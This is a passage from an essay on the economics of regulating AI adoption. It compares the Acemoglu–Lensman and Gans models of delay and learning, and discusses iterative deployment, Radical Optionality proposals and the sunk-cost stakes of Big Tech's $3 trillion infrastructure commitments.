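Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, extend this reasoning to a whole economy. In their model, each sector can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses, which they call a disaster, and some sectors already using it will be unable to switch back. They suggest the example of secondary education, where schools may be unable to stop using language models even after it becomes clear that students are learning less.

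A sector should adopt the technology when

G > μληL

where G is what the sector would gain this year, μ is the chance that the technology is harmful, λ is the yearly rate at which the harm would appear if it exists, η is the chance that the sector could not switch back, and L is everything it would then lose in later years. Each year without a disaster lowers μ, on the principle that "no news is good news", and more sectors can safely adopt.

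In their numerical example, μ starts at 20%, harm takes 20 years to appear on average, and half of the sectors using the technology would be stuck with it. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, full adoption should take about 40 years. By the same formula, no sector should adopt the new technology for roughly the first 18 years.

If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take even longer, almost 60 years. This surprising result follows from two assumptions. The first is that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so L grows quickly. The second is that most of the benefit lies far in the future, so a few years' delay forfeits little of it. If the possible damage is small compared with the technology's output, faster improvement instead justifies faster adoption.

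In this model, unregulated companies adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman would correct this with a tax on use, set highest in sectors where switching back would be hard and companies bear the least of the harm. If regulators can't set a separate tax for each sector, they can keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until it has a longer record of safety. This resembles the EU's stricter rules for high-risk systems, though the EU exempted the systems that companies released first.

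In the model, people learn about a disaster at the same speed whether every sector uses the technology or none does. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this simplification on the grounds that people can often recognise a possible misuse before the technology is widespread. They acknowledge that early use might teach something, which could justify trying the technology in a few sectors. The 40- and 60-year figures depend on numbers that nobody knows well, so they are better read as illustrations than as predictions.

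### Why Gans recommends earlier use

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, changes the assumption about learning in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). He assumes that the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI, so it rises from zero when nobody uses AI to certainty when everyone does.

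Early use is then partly an experiment. Suppose AI brings 10 units of benefit in each of two periods and, if harmful, also does 20 units of damage in each. A regulator that expected to learn nothing would allow it only if the chance of harm were below 50%. If the first period of full use would reveal any harm, and the regulator could then withdraw the system without loss, it would allow the system up to a 67% chance of harm. Between 50% and 67%, the regulator accepts an expected loss in the first period because it can withdraw the system before the second if it proves harmful.

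When adoption is irreversible, the advice depends on what the regulator would have done with no prospect of learning. An optimistic regulator is one that would have allowed AI even then. The table compares Gans's results for learning from use with those for learning that is independent of use, which Gans calls learning in a laboratory.

| How people learn | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
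|---|---|---|
| From real use | Adopt sooner | Optimists should slow down; pessimists may have reason to start |
| In a laboratory | No change | Optimists should slow down; pessimists should not change |

So the two models differ less than their recommendations suggest. In both models, an optimist who can't reverse adoption should be cautious. The recommendations differ mainly when adoption is reversible, or when a regulator is pessimistic but could learn something from limited use.

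Whether to wait or to learn by deploying depends on the harm. Gans argues that laboratory testing works well when a product behaves much the same way in use as it did in the test, as many drugs do, but badly when the harm depends on how people respond. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's work, gives misinformation, disruption to education and job losses as examples of such harms. British and American officials could measure Kimi K3's hacking ability before its weights were public, but how attached people would become to GPT-4o would have been hard to predict from a laboratory test. Since one system can pose both kinds of risk, a regulator may need to finish some tests before release and begin others afterwards.

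### When only deployment reveals the harm

The answer in the two-period example changes if the harm shows only in use. Suppose also that withdrawing the system causes a loss of at least 60, so a regulator that discovers the harm gains nothing by withdrawing it.

Full deployment is then worth 6. Waiting is worth 0 instead of 8, because the regulator would learn nothing by waiting. Releasing the system in the second period would have an expected value of minus 4, so the regulator would never release it.

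A pilot at one-tenth scale has an expected value of 7.8 units if it is certain to reveal any harm. It brings 1 unit of benefit in the first period. If the system is safe, the regulator expands it and gains 10 units in the second period, or 8 in expectation. If it is harmful, only a tenth of society is stuck with it, and the harm is 6 units, or 1.2 in expectation. Compared with full deployment, the pilot gives up 9 units of early benefit but has a 20% chance of avoiding 54 units of harm, an expected gain of 10.8.

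The pilot's advantage is small and disappears if it often misses the harm. If it detects a harmful system with probability q, then running the pilot and expanding when nothing goes wrong is worth

−3 + 10.8q

This exceeds 6 only when q is above about 83%. At 50% the plan is worth 2.4, well below full deployment, because the regulator has given up most of the early benefit and may still release a harmful system to everyone. If the pilot can't detect the harm at all, the regulator does better to keep it small than to expand it, but keeping it small is worth only 0.6.

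Gans's model assumes that a pilot covering a tenth of the economy has only a 10% chance of finding the harm, which makes the model especially unfavourable to small pilots. Under that assumption, the best first step in this example is to deploy to about 92% of users, which is worth 6.08. Yet *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024), an article for general readers, recommends small-scale experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage. That advice is sensible for harms that a small group can reveal, such as a common medical error, because a small pilot is more likely to find them than the model assumes.

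Some harms appear only at scale. Twenty Waymo cars, for instance, could not have blocked so much traffic during San Francisco's power cut. A regulator can learn more from a pilot by concentrating it. If the pilot covers a tenth of the country's users and they all live in a few towns, it may reveal effects that would be invisible if they were scattered. The regulator can also expand the pilot in several steps, deciding at each one whether to continue.

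Making withdrawal easier can help more than a pilot. If independent fallback systems and trained staff reduced w from 60 to 20, full deployment would be worth 14, compared with 7.8 for the perfect pilot, so it would be worth spending up to 6.2 units on those preparations.

### The case for early release

OpenAI calls its version of this approach iterative deployment, which means releasing a series of increasingly capable models and correcting problems as they appear. In a 2023 essay, *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, the company argued that releasing models gradually, instead of developing them in private and then suddenly releasing a very powerful one, gives people and governments time to understand AI, adapt to it and write rules for it. OpenAI also argued that no amount of laboratory testing can predict all the ways people will use or abuse a system.

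In the book *Permissionless Innovation*, the American policy analyst Adam Thierer argues more broadly that governments should allow new technologies by default and act only when someone can show that a technology would do serious harm. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) describes this approach as limiting government mostly to enforcing existing laws and encouraging voluntary standards.

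The best evidence for this view is that caution has often done harm. Winter and Bullock, who don't share Thierer's conclusion, accept that strict regulation of nuclear power has probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, because people went on breathing pollution from other fuels. Governments are also poor at predicting technology. A 1992 American law on home taping was nearly obsolete soon after it passed, because personal computers had changed how people copied music. In another paper, Gans finds that liability and other remedies applied after release often work better than restrictions before it.

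The case for early release is strongest when a regulator can act on what it learns. A company can fix a fault it finds in its own records, but a regulator first needs access to those records. The cost of withdrawing the system must also be low enough to make acting worthwhile, and early release doesn't ensure either condition.

Iterative deployment also tends to skip the pilot stage. ChatGPT, which OpenAI called a research preview, had 100 million users within two months of its release. Frequent releases make any one model easier to withdraw, since users can return to the previous one. But they also deepen dependence on the technology as a whole while companies and regulators are still learning about it.

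### Radical Optionality

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, propose that governments avoid heavy regulation for now and spend whatever it takes to prepare to regulate later. They assume that AI as important as the Industrial Revolution could arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what its risks will be, that a technology with significant military uses will eventually need some government oversight, and that building the institutions to provide it will take years.

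Much of their plan concerns information. Companies would publish their safety policies and send more sensitive details to a federal agency, and auditors would check both. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule the Biden administration proposed and its successor abandoned would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. They also want to protect employees who report a serious danger even if nobody has broken a law. They note that it would probably have been legal to release a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview without any warning.

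Governments would also need people who understand what they receive. Winter and Bullock recommend giving CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, a permanent legal basis and more money, since its British counterpart gets roughly ten times as much. They suggest a reserve corps of private experts the government could call on in an emergency. They would set security standards to prevent the theft of model weights, because a company can't delay the release of a model that a foreign government already has.

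Their legal proposals aim to keep rules easy to change. A regulator, rather than a statute, should define which models a law covers. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model whose final base training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. Governments could also write conditional rules that take effect only if a model passes a set danger threshold. And Congress should not override state AI laws before deciding what will replace them.

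The most serious objection is that governments may abuse the capacity they build. For this reason, Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers out of their recommendations, and they cite the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as a warning. The measures they recommend, such as better tests and more expert staff, are harder to use against a political opponent.

Another weakness is that the plan does little about dependence. Testing and reporting make it more likely that a regulator discovers a harm early, but they don't reduce w. A well-informed agency could still find that hospitals or schools can't work without a system. Fallback systems, practice without AI and Barnett's proposal to record where AI chips are would preserve choices that information alone does not. Most of these cost companies little, so they would pass the plan's own test.

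Winter and Bullock argue that proposals such as a treaty against frontier AI have no realistic chance of passing soon, so critics who want stricter rules now should support these measures in the meantime. That is a fair point, but holding off on regulation also has consequences, because companies keep deploying AI while governments prepare.

### What $3 trillion of commitments adds

Companies are also committing money at a pace that could make later limits look impossible. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* that by late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had promised more than $3 trillion in future spending on data centres, equipment and energy. Alphabet alone had promised over $1 trillion, nearly eight times its figure a year earlier. Some leases run for 30 years. Some of the money is for other things, such as Meta's consumer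 hardware.

Companies have not yet spent most of the $3 trillion, so that money is not a sunk cost and does not show that regulation has come too late. The sunk part is what they have already paid, about $1.1 trillion since 2023 for four of the five, according to Tom's Hardware's *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (2026).

The $3 trillion leaves out existing leases and debt, according to 凤凰网's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026) ("AI infrastructure sets off an arms race"). Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley estimated these at about $770 billion for seven companies, including the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom.

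| Item | Size | What a later regulator should weigh |
|---|---|---|
| Past capital spending, four companies | $1.1 trillion | The services the data centres can still provide, but not what they cost |
| Leases not yet begun, five companies | $1.3 trillion | Buildings that would stand empty |
| Other orders, five companies | $1.9 trillion | Workers and factories left idle |
| Existing debt and leases, seven companies | $770 billion | Damage to lenders and suppliers if borrowers default |

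A contract's price can greatly overstate the cost of cancelling it. Suppose a company has ordered a $1 billion data centre and the builder has used $300 million of labour and materials. Cancelling frees the other $700 million for other uses. The company may owe the builder a $200 million cancellation fee, but that moves money from one firm to another. If workers and machines stand idle for a few months at a cost of $50 million, the regulator should add $50 million to S, the switching cost in the earlier inequality. The value the finished data centre would have had for its users belongs in B.

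Similarly, a default on debt mainly moves a loss from the borrower to the lender, but it can do further damage if it spreads. According to Morgan Stanley's analysis, developers and suppliers can borrow against the technology companies' promises before those companies pay anything. A sudden cancellation could therefore bankrupt firms that have never made an AI model. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) found that AI investment was also bringing work to construction, trucking and energy firms and supporting American growth. These are good reasons to phase in a limit, as governments did with CFCs, but weaker reasons to reject one.

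Investment in data centres is at risk mainly from rules that restrict AI computing as a whole. If a regulator recalls one model, its maker can use the same data centre to run another.

Companies could also have waited. The economist Robert Pindyck explains in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) that a firm can often postpone an irreversible investment until it knows more. The technology companies invested before governments had settled the rules, and so gave up some of their own option value. A regulator that spared them because they had already invested would reward the nuclear executive's strategy.

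But unpredictable rules deter useful investment too. Gans cites research finding that patents on medical implants fell by 35% after an extension of product liability became possible. Conditional rules announced in advance, like those Winter and Bullock propose, would let companies price the risk before they sign contracts.

Some of the spending may never happen, since Axios notes that the companies could renegotiate their contracts. Stanciuc reports that the research firm Gartner has warned that much of the investment may never pay off.
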